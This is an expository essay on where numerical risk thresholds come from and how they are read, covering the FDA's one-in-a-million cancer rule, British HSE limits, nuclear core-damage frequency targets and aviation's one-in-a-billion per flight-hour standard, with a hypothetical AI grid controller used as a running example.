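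The rule that the FDA finally adopted in December 1987, summarised in *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule* (2026), does use a straight line. The line starts at the dose that gives about 1% of the animals cancer, at the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk. If that limit were 2%, the permitted concentration would be 1/20,000 of that dose. The FDA reported that commenters clearly agreed that risks of about one in a million were insignificant, but agreed less about higher risks. Some had argued that 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000 might be insignificant too. The current text in the online federal regulations (eCFR) still refers to a maximum lifetime cancer risk of one in a million in the test animals.

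One commenter in 1987 thought the actual risk was probably between one in a million and a much lower level that nobody could determine. One in a million is an upper bound, so it can't be used to forecast how many people will get cancer, and it isn't anyone's degree of belief that a particular consumer will. The FDA said that such apparently precise numbers came partly from scientific and policy judgments.

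### Kelly's telephone survey

In 1991 the toxicologist Kathryn Kelly tried to find out where the one-in-a-million figure came from. She and her colleagues searched databases and telephoned the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the FDA, Greenpeace, two former heads of the EPA and many others. No official at any agency that used the figure knew its basis or could produce a document that gave it. One respondent thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another had assumed that people simply liked the phrase.

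Kelly traced the number back to one that Mantel pulled out of a hat, and called it completely arbitrary. She was right that nobody derived it from evidence about what risks people should accept. But the move from 1 in 100 million to one in a million was less arbitrary, because the FDA compared several levels and published its reasons. Kelly also counted only two comments on the proposed rules, whereas the FDA's 1979 notice refers to many. The notice was written closer to the events, and her 1991 telephone survey could show only what officials knew by then.

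Her other main finding is that the threshold's meaning changed. The FDA had introduced one in a million as a level of "essentially zero" risk, below which it would take no further interest in a residue, and had specifically said that this was not the same as an acceptable level. Later users treated it as the most risk that anyone should have to bear. Kelly compares this to an agency deciding to ignore speeds below one mile per hour because it can't tell whether a car is completely still, and one mile per hour then becoming the motorway speed limit.

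The difference would matter for a grid controller whose risk is three in a million. If one in a million is the level below which the regulator requires no further examination, the controller needs a closer look but might still get its licence if it prevents enough ordinary blackouts. If one in a million is a maximum, the controller fails whatever its benefits.

### The EPA's range

The FDA and the EPA began to assess cancer risks systematically in the mid-1970s. In 1980 the Supreme Court pushed other agencies to do the same when it struck down a workplace limit on benzene. The workplace safety agency had tried to reduce benzene as far as technology allowed, without first considering whether actual exposures posed a significant risk. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* describes the ruling as a strong signal that agencies needed to calculate risks before regulating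 them.

The EPA was slow to set a target against which to compare calculated risks. According to Kelly, its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1986) names no target. A separate manual that year, for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, gave a range of lifetime risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. The national plan for such sites, revised in 1990, narrowed the range to between 1 in 10,000 and one in a million. It described one in a million as a "point of departure" for discussion and allowed the EPA to accept risks above 1 in 10,000 in some circumstances.

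For new waste incinerators, New Jersey treated risks below one in a million as negligible and risks above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and judged those in between case by case.

In practice, regulators often accepted risks higher than one in a million. In 1987, Curtis Travis and colleagues examined 132 federal decisions and concluded that regulators were in effect accepting a risk of about 1 in 10,000. Target risks in different EPA rules for arsenic varied by a factor of a million. Kelly thought that agencies applied the one-in-a-million limit mainly where the public was most afraid, as with waste sites and pesticides. Congress later wrote the limit into the Food Quality Protection Act, which allows a cancer risk of no more than one in a million from pesticide residues in raw and processed foods (Turner 2011).

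### From a lifetime to a year

A lifetime risk of one in a million, spread evenly over 70 years, is about 1 in 70 million per year. This is only an average, because most cancers occur late in life. A risk of one in a million every year adds up to about 70 in a million over the same period, which is within the EPA's range but close to its lenient end.

People also use the number without a unit of time. In 1979 the physicist Richard Wilson published a list of activities that each raise a person's chance of death by one in a million. Dini's *One in a Million* reprinted the list in 2000. The list includes travelling 10 miles by bicycle or 300 miles by car, smoking 1.4 cigarettes, and eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter, which can contain a mould poison that causes liver cancer. Someone who cycles 10 miles once a year reaches an annual limit of one in a million, while doing it every day carries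 365 times that risk.

Wilson's entries also rest on different kinds of evidence. We can estimate the danger of driving as a frequency by dividing deaths by miles driven, with those miles as the reference class. Deaths due to peanut butter can't be counted that way, so that entry has to come from a dose model. Dini quotes the toxicologist Alice Ottoboni's warning that a cancer figure of one in a million gives people the false impression that exactly one person in every million will fall ill and that someone could identify the cause.

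### The annual figure in Britain

British writing on acceptable risk in the early 1970s often gave no numbers. Gadian, who wrote *The Principle of Acceptable Risk* (1974), was the medical officer of a dye factory in Manchester, in an industry whose chemicals had given many workers bladder cancer. He wanted the chance of illness for a trained worker who followed every precaution to be "practically nil", and he thought risks at work were acceptable if they were about as common as the risks of everyday life. He warned engineers that a doctor pressed for an exact figure would only be guessing.

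He thought so because more than 90% of deaths from these tumours occurred in people who had never worked with the chemicals, the disease took 18 years on average to appear, and nobody who had joined his factory in the 21 years since it tightened its precautions had developed a tumour. He expected at most one extra case in the rest of the century. If the factory had 1,000 exposed workers, one case in 26 years would be a risk of about 1 in 26,000 per worker per year, so "practically nil" could mean almost 40 cases per million workers per year.

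Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) later turned the idea into numerical limits, first for nuclear power stations in 1988, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, and then for other industries in 2001. HSE normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable. It calls a risk below one in a million per year "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Between these limits, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE justifies the lower limit mainly on the ground that it is tiny compared with the ordinary risk of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime.

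HSE's number is the yearly risk of death for one person in a specified situation, such as living beside a chemical plant. For common jobs, this risk can be estimated by counting deaths among large numbers of workers. For a rare explosion, it has to be estimated from a model of the plant, so it is hard to call the result an observed frequency.

The grid controller's certificate limits something else again, the probability of a blackout that kills anyone at all. Suppose the region has five million people, that each fatal blackout kills eight of them, and that everyone is equally at risk. Limits of one in a million would then allow very different numbers of blackouts:

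| What the limit of one in a million applies to | Fatal blackouts it allows |
|---|---|
| Any fatal blackout, per year (the certificate) | 1 in a million years |
| Each resident's death, over 70 years (the period used for cancer) | 1 in about 110 years |
| Each resident's death, per year (HSE's boundary) | about 5 in 8 years |

A developer could cause a fatal blackout more than once every two years and still keep each resident's risk within the "broadly acceptable" level. HSE would be unlikely to accept that, and it has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. Under that criterion, an accident with 50 or more deaths is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

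### Thresholds for AI

Proposals for AI have borrowed their numbers mainly from nuclear power and aviation, where the limit applies to an accident. Russell compares the risk of losing control of an AI system with the one-in-a-million meltdown risk that society already accepts, whereas the nuclear standard in Dalrymple's 2024 programme thesis allows a risk a hundred times higher. American nuclear regulators also have a one-in-a-million guideline for large releases of radioactivity, and aviation uses one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures. A developer who argues by analogy therefore has several numbers to choose from.

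No government appears to have set a limit on the annual probability of harm from AI systems. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these by a model's capabilities instead of by a probability. Their published frameworks mostly do so.

The reactor comparison also leaves out how many people an accident would kill. If losing control of an AI system killed everyone, each person's risk of death from it would equal the probability of the accident. At one in a million per year, everyone's risk would be exactly at HSE's "broadly acceptable" boundary. Expected deaths would be about 8,000 a year in a world of eight billion people, and the probability of extinction within a century would be about 1 in 10,000.

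## How nuclear regulators read targets per reactor-year

The American nuclear guideline of one in a million applies to one reactor for one year, much as the grid certificate applies to one controller. Engineers calculate a reactor's figure from a model of the plant and compare it with the guideline. They have argued since the 1970s about whether that figure is a frequency or an opinion.

### From a failed pump to a core damage frequency

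A *probabilistic risk assessment* begins with a list of *initiating events*, such as a burst pipe or the loss of outside electricity, and a yearly frequency for each. An *event tree* traces what could follow each event, branching wherever a safety system may work or fail. Most branches end with the reactor safely shut down, and the rest end in *core damage*, in which the fuel overheats and begins to melt. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of a system and works back to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it.

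Suppose (with invented numbers) that a plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year and has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails to start once in 50 attempts. If they fail independently, both fail with a probability of 0.0004. The fault tree also needs a branch for causes that disable both at once, such as contaminated fuel, with a probability of, say, 0.0006. Together these make 0.001. If the operators then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten, the frequency of this route to core damage is

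0.03 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000003 per year

The 0.03 is a rate and the other two numbers are probabilities, so the result has the same unit as the initiating event. Adding up all such routes gives the *core damage frequency*. EDF Energy, the British arm of the French power company, uses software that connects the fault trees to the event trees, and covers every operating state from full power to refuelling.

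Some of the inputs come from operating records. In the 1970s a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany found its emergency shutdown system out of action. Staff of the American regulator, the NRC, divided this one failure by 659 reactor-years of experience, which gives about 1.5 failures per 1,000 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a failure goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The probability that the system is out of action when it is needed is therefore about 6 in 100,000.

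Other inputs are much less certain, so analysts give each one a range of values with weights. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the core damage frequency, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of frequencies.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The first full assessment of this kind began in 1972, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, recruited the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen persuaded the commission's adviser Stephen Hanauer that adding up very many chains of component failures could give a meaningful estimate, though Hanauer wondered whether they dared try it yet. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

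Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but found many of the calculations deficient.

Rasmussen's team had often used engineers' opinions where data were missing. Lewis's panel thought this necessary and appropriate, because the team could have drawn no numerical conclusions without subjective probabilities. The panel pointed to horse racing, where the odds just before the start are subjective probabilities and agree remarkably well with the results over many races. It also noted that the engineers had given opinions on single steps, many of which they had seen before, and not on the overall probability of a core melt. The panel worried mainly about events nobody had any experience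 of, such as a reactor pressure vessel rupturing.

The racing comparison supports engineers' opinions about pumps, which fail often enough for engineers to learn when they are wrong. It gives less support to opinions about failures nobody has seen. Lewis and colleagues also complained that the study's team had not labelled which numbers came from opinion, which from experiments and which from models, so readers couldn't tell how far the figure of 1 in 20,000 rested on counts and how far on belief.

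The panel wrote down the same rule that the grid's verifier uses, which is to average the failure probabilities under all the models, weighting each by the degree of belief that its model is correct. As a shortcut, Rasmussen's team had instead taken one optimistic and one pessimistic model, multiplied their probabilities and used the square root of the product.

The panel's example was the failure of three neighbouring control rods, each of which fails one time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred causes the other two rods to fail, the probability is one in a million. The shortcut takes the geometric mean of these two numbers, which is one in a billion. Their ordinary average is about one in two million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles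 the mind".

### Why wider uncertainty raises the figure

Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were sure that its stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. Lewis repeated that criticism on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*.

Rasmussen's team mostly used a *log-normal* distribution, a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude, and reported its median, the value with half the weight on each side. Some readers took it for the mean, which is higher because a few large values pull the average up. If the uncertainty factor is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, then a median of 1 in 20,000 gives these means:

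| Uncertainty factor | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,400 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 30 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 2,400 |

A regulator that limits the mean to 1 in 10,000 would accept the reactor in the top row and reject the other two, although all three have the same median. The three rows could describe the same plant, since they differ only in how confident the analysts are.

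The panel also considered accidents that no analyst had thought of. No assessment can list every accident sequence, and one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a figure well below the limit set by experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, later objected that plant assessments were based on the assumptions that ageing causes no damage, that pressure vessels never fail and that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

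In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. An NRC history describes probabilistic risk assessment as dead after that.

About two months later, the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The feedwater pumps had stopped, a relief valve had stuck open, and the operators had cut back the emergency cooling water. Rasmussen's team had identified such disturbances, along with small leaks and human error, as important contributors to risk, and the Lewis panel had criticised the NRC for neglecting them.

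The accident gave less support to the study's absolute figure. If American plants had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, a core-melt frequency of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would have meant only a 2.5% probability of a melt in that time.

### A probability spread over a frequency

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought that frequentists and subjectivists were both right but used the word "probability" for two different ideas. They kept *frequency* for the result of repeated trials, including trials imagined in a thought experiment. They used *probability* for a degree of belief, on a scale fixed by blind draws from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons.

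If a reactor could be run for millions of years, the average number of core melts per year would be a frequency, φ. Nobody knows its value, so the analyst spreads credence over the possible values. Kaplan and Garrick called this a "probability of frequency". It allowed them to state how confident they were in a risk curve, which they said analysts are always asked when they present one.

The analyst's credence that a core melt will happen next year is the average of these possible frequencies, each weighted by its credence p(φ):

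P(core melt next year) ≈ ∫ φ × p(φ) dφ

The right-hand side is the mean of the distribution.

Suppose an analyst has a credence of 0.9 that the frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year and 0.1 that it is 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 9,200 per year. The plant's long-run rate would be one of the two frequencies, not the mean, as with the controller's 9.1 in 10 million. The mean is a credence, even though it is expressed in events per year, like a frequency.

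The nuclear engineer George Apostolakis, later an NRC commissioner, defended the subjectivist view of probability in *The Concept of Probability in Safety Assessments of Technological Systems*, published in *Science* in 1990. Assessments of rare accidents have to combine expert opinion with test results and statistics, and he argued that only the theory of degrees of belief provides a framework for doing so. He separated a model of the world, such as a constant failure rate for pumps, from the analyst's uncertainty about the model's parameters and assumptions. Both involve degrees of belief. On this view, past frequencies are evidence the analyst uses to form a probability, not the probability itself.

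For Kaplan and Garrick, φ is a hypothetical frequency, so it depends on what would happen in years that will never occur. Apostolakis avoids this difficulty by treating φ as only a parameter in a model. But then no number in the assessment describes the plant alone, and a resident may ask whose belief the assessment reports.

Kaplan and Garrick argued that two rational people with the same information must arrive at the same probabilities. This requires them to start from the same prior, so Atwood looked for rules for setting it that nobody could accuse of favouring one side.

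The prior matters especially for accidents nobody has imagined. Kaplan and Garrick put these in a category called "other" and proposed estimating its frequency by Bayes' theorem, on the evidence that no such accident has happened yet. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. With no such accident in that time, the Jeffreys prior gives a mean frequency of 1 in 40,000 per reactor-year, which is 25 times one in a million. To get a lower estimate from the same record, an analyst has to choose a prior that gives more weight to low frequencies.

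### Three wordings of one guideline

Regulators discussed a limit of one in a million before they had any assessment to compare with it. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from August 2025, traces the number to 1973, when Atomic Energy Commission staff suggested one in a million per reactor-year as the limit for a serious accident. In 1976 the NRC's independent advisers on reactor safety proposed the same figure for accidents about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. In 1980 these advisers drafted a fuller set of limits and applied them to expected values, so that the figures would reflect some of the uncertainty.

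The NRC's final policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants* (1986), sets two numerical health objectives. A plant should add at most 0.1% to nearby people's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and at most 0.1% to their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The statement also proposes a guideline that the "overall mean frequency" of a large release of radioactive material should be below one in a million per year of reactor operation. It treats the numerical objectives as "aiming points", so a plant doesn't break the law just by missing one. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) confirms that the policy "was not a regulation", although it shaped how the NRC decides whether old plants need improvements.

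In additional views printed with the statement, Commissioner James Asselstine restated the guideline as a "chance per year". Commissioner Frederick Bernthal preferred to count accidents across the United States. He wanted severe core damage to be expected no more than once in 100 years on average, and an accident with substantial damage outside the plant no more than once in 1,000 years.

With 100 reactors, Bernthal's goals come to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If "substantial damage" and "large release" mean roughly the same thing, his second goal allows ten times as many such accidents as the guideline, under which 100 reactors would have one large release in 10,000 years. His goals apply to the industry as a whole, so with 400 reactors each would have to be four times safer than with 100.

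The company General Atomic had proposed a similar reading in the early 1980s. It said that an accident rated at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year had a 50% chance of never happening during the whole American nuclear programme, and that an accident rated at one in a million had a 99% chance of never happening. These percentages imply a programme of about 7,000 reactor-years, or 100 reactors running for 70 years.

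The three wordings can lead to different verdicts even when the calculated risk per reactor is the same. The middle and right-hand columns show two invented states of knowledge about 100 reactors. In the middle column, engineers know that each reactor has a frequency of one in a million. In the right-hand column, they have a credence of 1 in 1,000 that all the reactors share a design flaw, which would cause a large release once in 1,000 years at each plant. Without the flaw, there is no risk.

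| | Known frequency | Possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Mean frequency per reactor-year | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance per year at one plant | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 or 0 |
| Large releases expected in 40 years, all plants | 0.004 | 4 or 0 |
| Credence in at least one in 40 years | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The mean frequency is the same in both columns. But if "chance" refers to the plant and not to anyone's opinion, the chance per year is a thousand times too high when the flaw exists. In that case the country would have a large release about every ten years, far more often than Bernthal's goal allows. He could also have averaged over the two possibilities, but his wording suggests comparing the goal with the accident record, and after a few decades of accidents nobody would still quote the average.

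### The record of core damage

Five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage: Three Mile Island Unit 2 in 1979, Chernobyl Unit 4 in 1986 and three units at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld et al., 2012) counts only Chernobyl and the three Fukushima units, which gives four in 14,500 reactor-years, or 1 in 3,625. The paper rounds this down to 1 in 5,000 and still finds it 200 times higher than a 1990 NRC estimate for core melts that escape containment.

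The choice of what to count changes the comparison with the predictions. One tsunami damaged all three Fukushima units, so someone who counts accidents gets three instead of five. Someone else may add the two French gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent, where a small amount of fuel melted in 1969 and again in 1980. For roughly 20,000 reactor-years, the possibilities are:

| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Probability of at least this many at 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 20,000 |
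|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with severe core damage | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 32% | 8% |
| Reactors with severe core damage | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 5% | 0.4% |
| The same, plus Saint-Laurent | 7 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.5% | 0.01% |

The last two columns assume that events are independent. That is reasonable for the three accidents but wrong for the three Fukushima units, so the top row is the fairest test of the predictions. It is consistent with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and is mild evidence against 1 in 20,000. The count of reactors is still the right one for estimating how many cores will melt.

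Another dispute concerns which reactors resemble the ones under assessment. An American regulator might leave out Chernobyl, because its design was unlike that of Western plants and it lacked their kind of containment building, but would then also have to leave out the years that reactors of that design ran safely. The United States alone has had one core melt in nearly 5,000 reactor-years. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year, which includes every prediction for core damage in this section.

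Pooling the years also assumes that the risk stays constant, although operators improve plants after each accident. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, used a model that gives recent years more weight. After Fukushima, its estimate of the risk of a core melt somewhere in the world in the following year rose about tenfold. A method that weights all past years equally would show a much smaller change.

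Large releases are harder to reconcile with a rate of one in a million per reactor-year. At that rate, 20,000 reactor-years should produce 0.02 large releases, but the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima both caused one. The probability of two or more would be about 1 in 5,000. American reactors have had none, but the expected number at one in a million is only about 0.005, so their record can't distinguish that rate from one a hundred times higher.

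### How regulators use the figures now

In 1989 the NRC drafted an update of the Reactor Safety Study for five plants and sent it to outside reviewers. The final version, published in 1990, gave the full distribution of estimated core damage frequency for each plant. For internal events at the Surry plant in Virginia, which the original study had also covered, the median was about 1 in 43,000 per year and the mean about 1 in 25,000.

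American regulators have since used such figures mostly for comparisons. Under NRC guidance dating from 1998, a plant that wants to change its licensed equipment or procedures estimates how much the change would raise the mean core damage frequency. An increase below one in a million per year counts as very small. An increase between that and 1 in 100,000 is normally acceptable only if the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000. The NRC combines these numbers with qualitative engineering judgment.

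Comparisons are more reliable than absolute figures because many errors affect both figures being compared. If an analyst assumes that outside power fails half as often as it does, the risk estimates before and after a change to the plant will both be too low. A grid regulator could likewise ask whether a software update makes the controller more dangerous, although both calculations would omit any relay fault missing from the world model.

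The large-release guideline was hard to apply, partly because the 1986 statement didn't define "large". Staff recommended in 1993 that the NRC stop looking for a definition, since one in a million was stricter than the health objectives. They turned to the frequency of large *early* releases, which happen before people nearby can leave. A staff paper, NRC (1998), describes deriving the limit for early releases from the health objectives. The usual limit is 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times the original guideline.

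These limits apply to annual averages, which can hide short periods of high risk. If maintenance makes core damage 100 times more likely for 1% of the year, those three or four days add about as much risk as all the other days combined. In 2000, NRC staff proposed making it a separate safety goal to avoid severe core damage (NRC 2000), but the 1986 statement remains the agency's policy.

Core damage frequency suits reactors with solid fuel cooled by ordinary water. Some new designs use molten salt or have fuel that is very hard to melt, so "core damage" may not describe their worst accidents. For these, developers can use an industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020. It plots the mean frequency of each accident sequence against the radiation dose at the site boundary, and also requires the 5th and 95th percentiles. TerraPower used the method for its sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, and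 NRC staff completed the reactor's safety evaluation in December 2025.

The method counts frequencies per plant-year instead of per reactor-year because one plant may contain several small reactors. Under the older unit, a plant with twelve reactors could meet a limit of one in a million for each reactor and still expose its neighbours to a risk of twelve in a million a year.

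## How aviation regulators read targets per flight-hour

Aviation regulators set a separate limit per flight-hour for each kind of failure on a type of aircraft. For the worst failures, the limit is on the order of one in a billion. The grid controller runs all year round, so its limit of one in a million per year is about one in nine billion per hour, roughly nine times stricter than the aviation limit.

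American regulations require any catastrophic failure condition on an airliner to be "extremely improbable", and forbid any that results from a single failure. A *failure condition* is what a failure does to the aircraft, such as a total loss of steering, whichever parts broke. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular with the number AC 25.1309-1B, explains how manufacturers can show that they comply. It grades failure conditions by severity:

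| Class | Typical effect | Probability term | Limit per flight-hour (order of) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress or injuries, crew less able to cope | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

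On this scale, a blackout that killed eight people would be catastrophic, while one that killed a single resident might be only hazardous, with a limit a hundred times higher. Both count simply as harm under the grid certificate.

The single-failure rule applies before any calculation and requires manufacturers to assume that any one part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to design the aircraft to survive it. The grid controller would break an equivalent rule if one wrong command from it could cause a fatal blackout, whatever its certified figure.

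### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the target while certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these. Systems on a new aircraft should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight-hours.

That limit covered all catastrophic failure conditions together, and adding up the probability of every hazard proved "onerous and somewhat impractical". The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share:

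0.000001 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.000000001 per flight-hour

The first number, the accident rate, is a rounded frequency that anyone can check by dividing accidents by hours flown. The tenth is a rough estimate of the share of those accidents caused by system failures. The hundred, the assumed number of catastrophic failure conditions in an aircraft, is a convention, and the result depends on it as much as on the accident record. An aircraft with 500 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a combined rate of one catastrophic failure in 2 million hours, five times what the regulators intended.

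The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the number since. It justifies the number by arguing that aircraft designed under this guidance, including the rule about single failures, have been acceptably safe in service, and it does not repeat the derivation.

### A backup that fails silently

The *average probability per flight-hour* is the number of times engineers predict that a failure condition will occur during the whole life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, engineers calculate it in four steps. They work out the length and profile of an average flight, calculate the probability of the failure condition on one such flight, average over all the flights in a relevant period, and divide by the length of the flight:

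average per hour = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / (N × T)

P₁ to P_N are the probabilities on each of N flights, and T is the length of the average flight in hours.

The averaging matters when a failure can go unnoticed. In one FAA example, flights average 2.5 hours and a catastrophic failure condition requires two failures. A working part fails once in 10 million hours. Its backup fails once in 250,000 hours, but no one notices until the next inspection. Mechanics inspect the backup every 1,000 hours, or 400 flights.

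On each flight the working part has a probability of 2.5 in 10 million of failing. The probability that the backup has already failed grows from one flight to the next:

| Flight since the last check | Probability that the backup has failed | Catastrophe per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| 200th | 1 in 500 | 2 in 10 billion |
| 400th | 1 in 250 | 4 in 10 billion |
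| Any flight with a failed backup | 1 | 1 in 10 million |

The average over the 400 flights is about 2 in 10 billion per hour, well within the limit. (The FAA's example uses the last flight's probability for all of them, which is simpler and more cautious.) But if we know the state of an aircraft's backup, its risk of a catastrophe by this route is either almost zero, because the backup works, or 500 times the average, because it has failed. The passengers can't tell which, just as the grid's residents can't tell whether the relays have the hidden fault.

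Averaging over a long flight can hide risk too. Suppose a fault matters only during landing and has a probability of 5 in a billion on each flight. Spread over a ten-hour flight, that would be half of one in a billion per hour, within the limit. The FAA doesn't allow this. It has manufacturers divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is, which gives 5 in a billion and exceeds the limit. (For a catastrophic condition, "of the order of" normally allows a factor of three.)

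### What the 2024 rule changed

Until recently, American regulations allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft even if a hidden failure could leave it one further failure away from a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a set of amendments that took effect that September, responds to accidents and incidents to which such hidden failures contributed.

Manufacturers must now eliminate significant hidden failures where practical. If a catastrophe needs only two failures and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, they must also show that adding further protection is impractical, and then meet two new limits. The probability that the hidden failure is present may be at most 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the remaining failure may have a rate of at most about 1 in 100,000 per hour. These limits apply in addition to the one in a billion, and they can reject designs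 that have a lower average risk than an acceptable one:

| Hidden failure present | Rate of the remaining failure per hour | Product per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250 | 1 in 10 million | 0.4 in a billion | Fails, hidden too often |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 in a billion | Fails, too risky once hidden |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | Passes |

The first row describes the aircraft with the silent backup. Its manufacturer could meet the new limit by having mechanics check the backup every 250 hours instead of every 1,000.

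The amendments also apply the same safety criteria to most of the aircraft's systems, because systems that used to be separate now share computers and power. They make essential maintenance checks mandatory and require manufacturers to consider how a failed system could overload the aircraft's structure. European regulators adopted similar criteria for hidden failures in 2020.

A grid regulator could copy the limit on remaining risk by requiring that the annual probability of a fatal blackout stay below, say, 1 in 1,000 even if the relays have the hidden fault. Under Theory B that probability is 1 in 10, so the controller would fail this requirement, although its average probability of 9.1 in 10 million is within the certificate's limit.

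### Two definitions of "extremely improbable"

The FAA also defines an extremely improbable failure condition in words, as one "not anticipated to occur" during the combined working lives of all aircraft of one type.

The two definitions agree for small fleets. Suppose 500 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, for a total of 30 million. A failure condition at the numerical limit has a 3% probability of ever occurring, so it is reasonable not to expect it. With 20,000 aircraft, the total is 1.2 billion hours and the probability is about 70%. The condition still meets the numerical limit, but most people would expect it to happen.

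The numerical definition is closest to the frequency reading, and it specifies the reference class as all the hours flown by all aircraft of the type. But the figure is a prediction, since the manufacturer needs it before any of those hours have been flown. The calculation also assumes that parts have constant failure rates and that mechanics maintain them as approved. These assumptions resemble the repeatable conditions in Gillies' long-run propensity theory.

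The definition in words fits the degree-of-belief reading better, because it depends on what someone anticipates. The FAA asks for "convincing evidence" that the condition won't occur in service, but doesn't say how confident anyone must be. The regulator has to believe a simple claim about frequency, that the condition will occur zero times.

Where the words and the numbers conflict, the words take precedence. If experience indicates that a failure condition can occur, the FAA does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion per flight-hour as sufficient. It also says that its numbers are not accident-rate goals or expectations. If a hundred failure conditions were each at that limit, together they would cause about three catastrophes in the fleet of 500, although no one would anticipate any particular one.

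### Judgment and the limits of testing

The FAA wants calculations to supplement engineering judgment, not replace it. For a simple system much like those already in wide use, experienced engineers may judge a catastrophic failure extremely improbable without a calculation. For a complex new system, they normally need a calculation, but it is generally not enough because its inputs are uncertain. The manufacturer may ignore some failures because they are so physically implausible, but the FAA doesn't allow it to justify this with probabilistic arguments.

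The calculation also leaves out important causes of accidents. The FAA considers it infeasible to put numbers on pilots' mistakes. If a warning is clear and the response isn't too demanding, analysts assume that the crew responds correctly. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, put a probability on operators' errors. Software gets an assurance level instead of a failure probability.

Even some of the inputs are partly conventions. The FAA lists standard probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification. For the chance that a flight needs a stall warning, it lists both 1 in 100 and, from a later study, 4 in a million. If a failure matters only on such flights, its estimated risk is 2,500 times lower with the second value.

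No one can test a complete system for long enough to confirm the result either. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in 10 billion hours, which is close to the grid controller's limit. One copy of a system that just meets this requirement would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to about 114 years, but a reliable estimate needs more than one failure.

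Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to record how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs, then extrapolate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was gone and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

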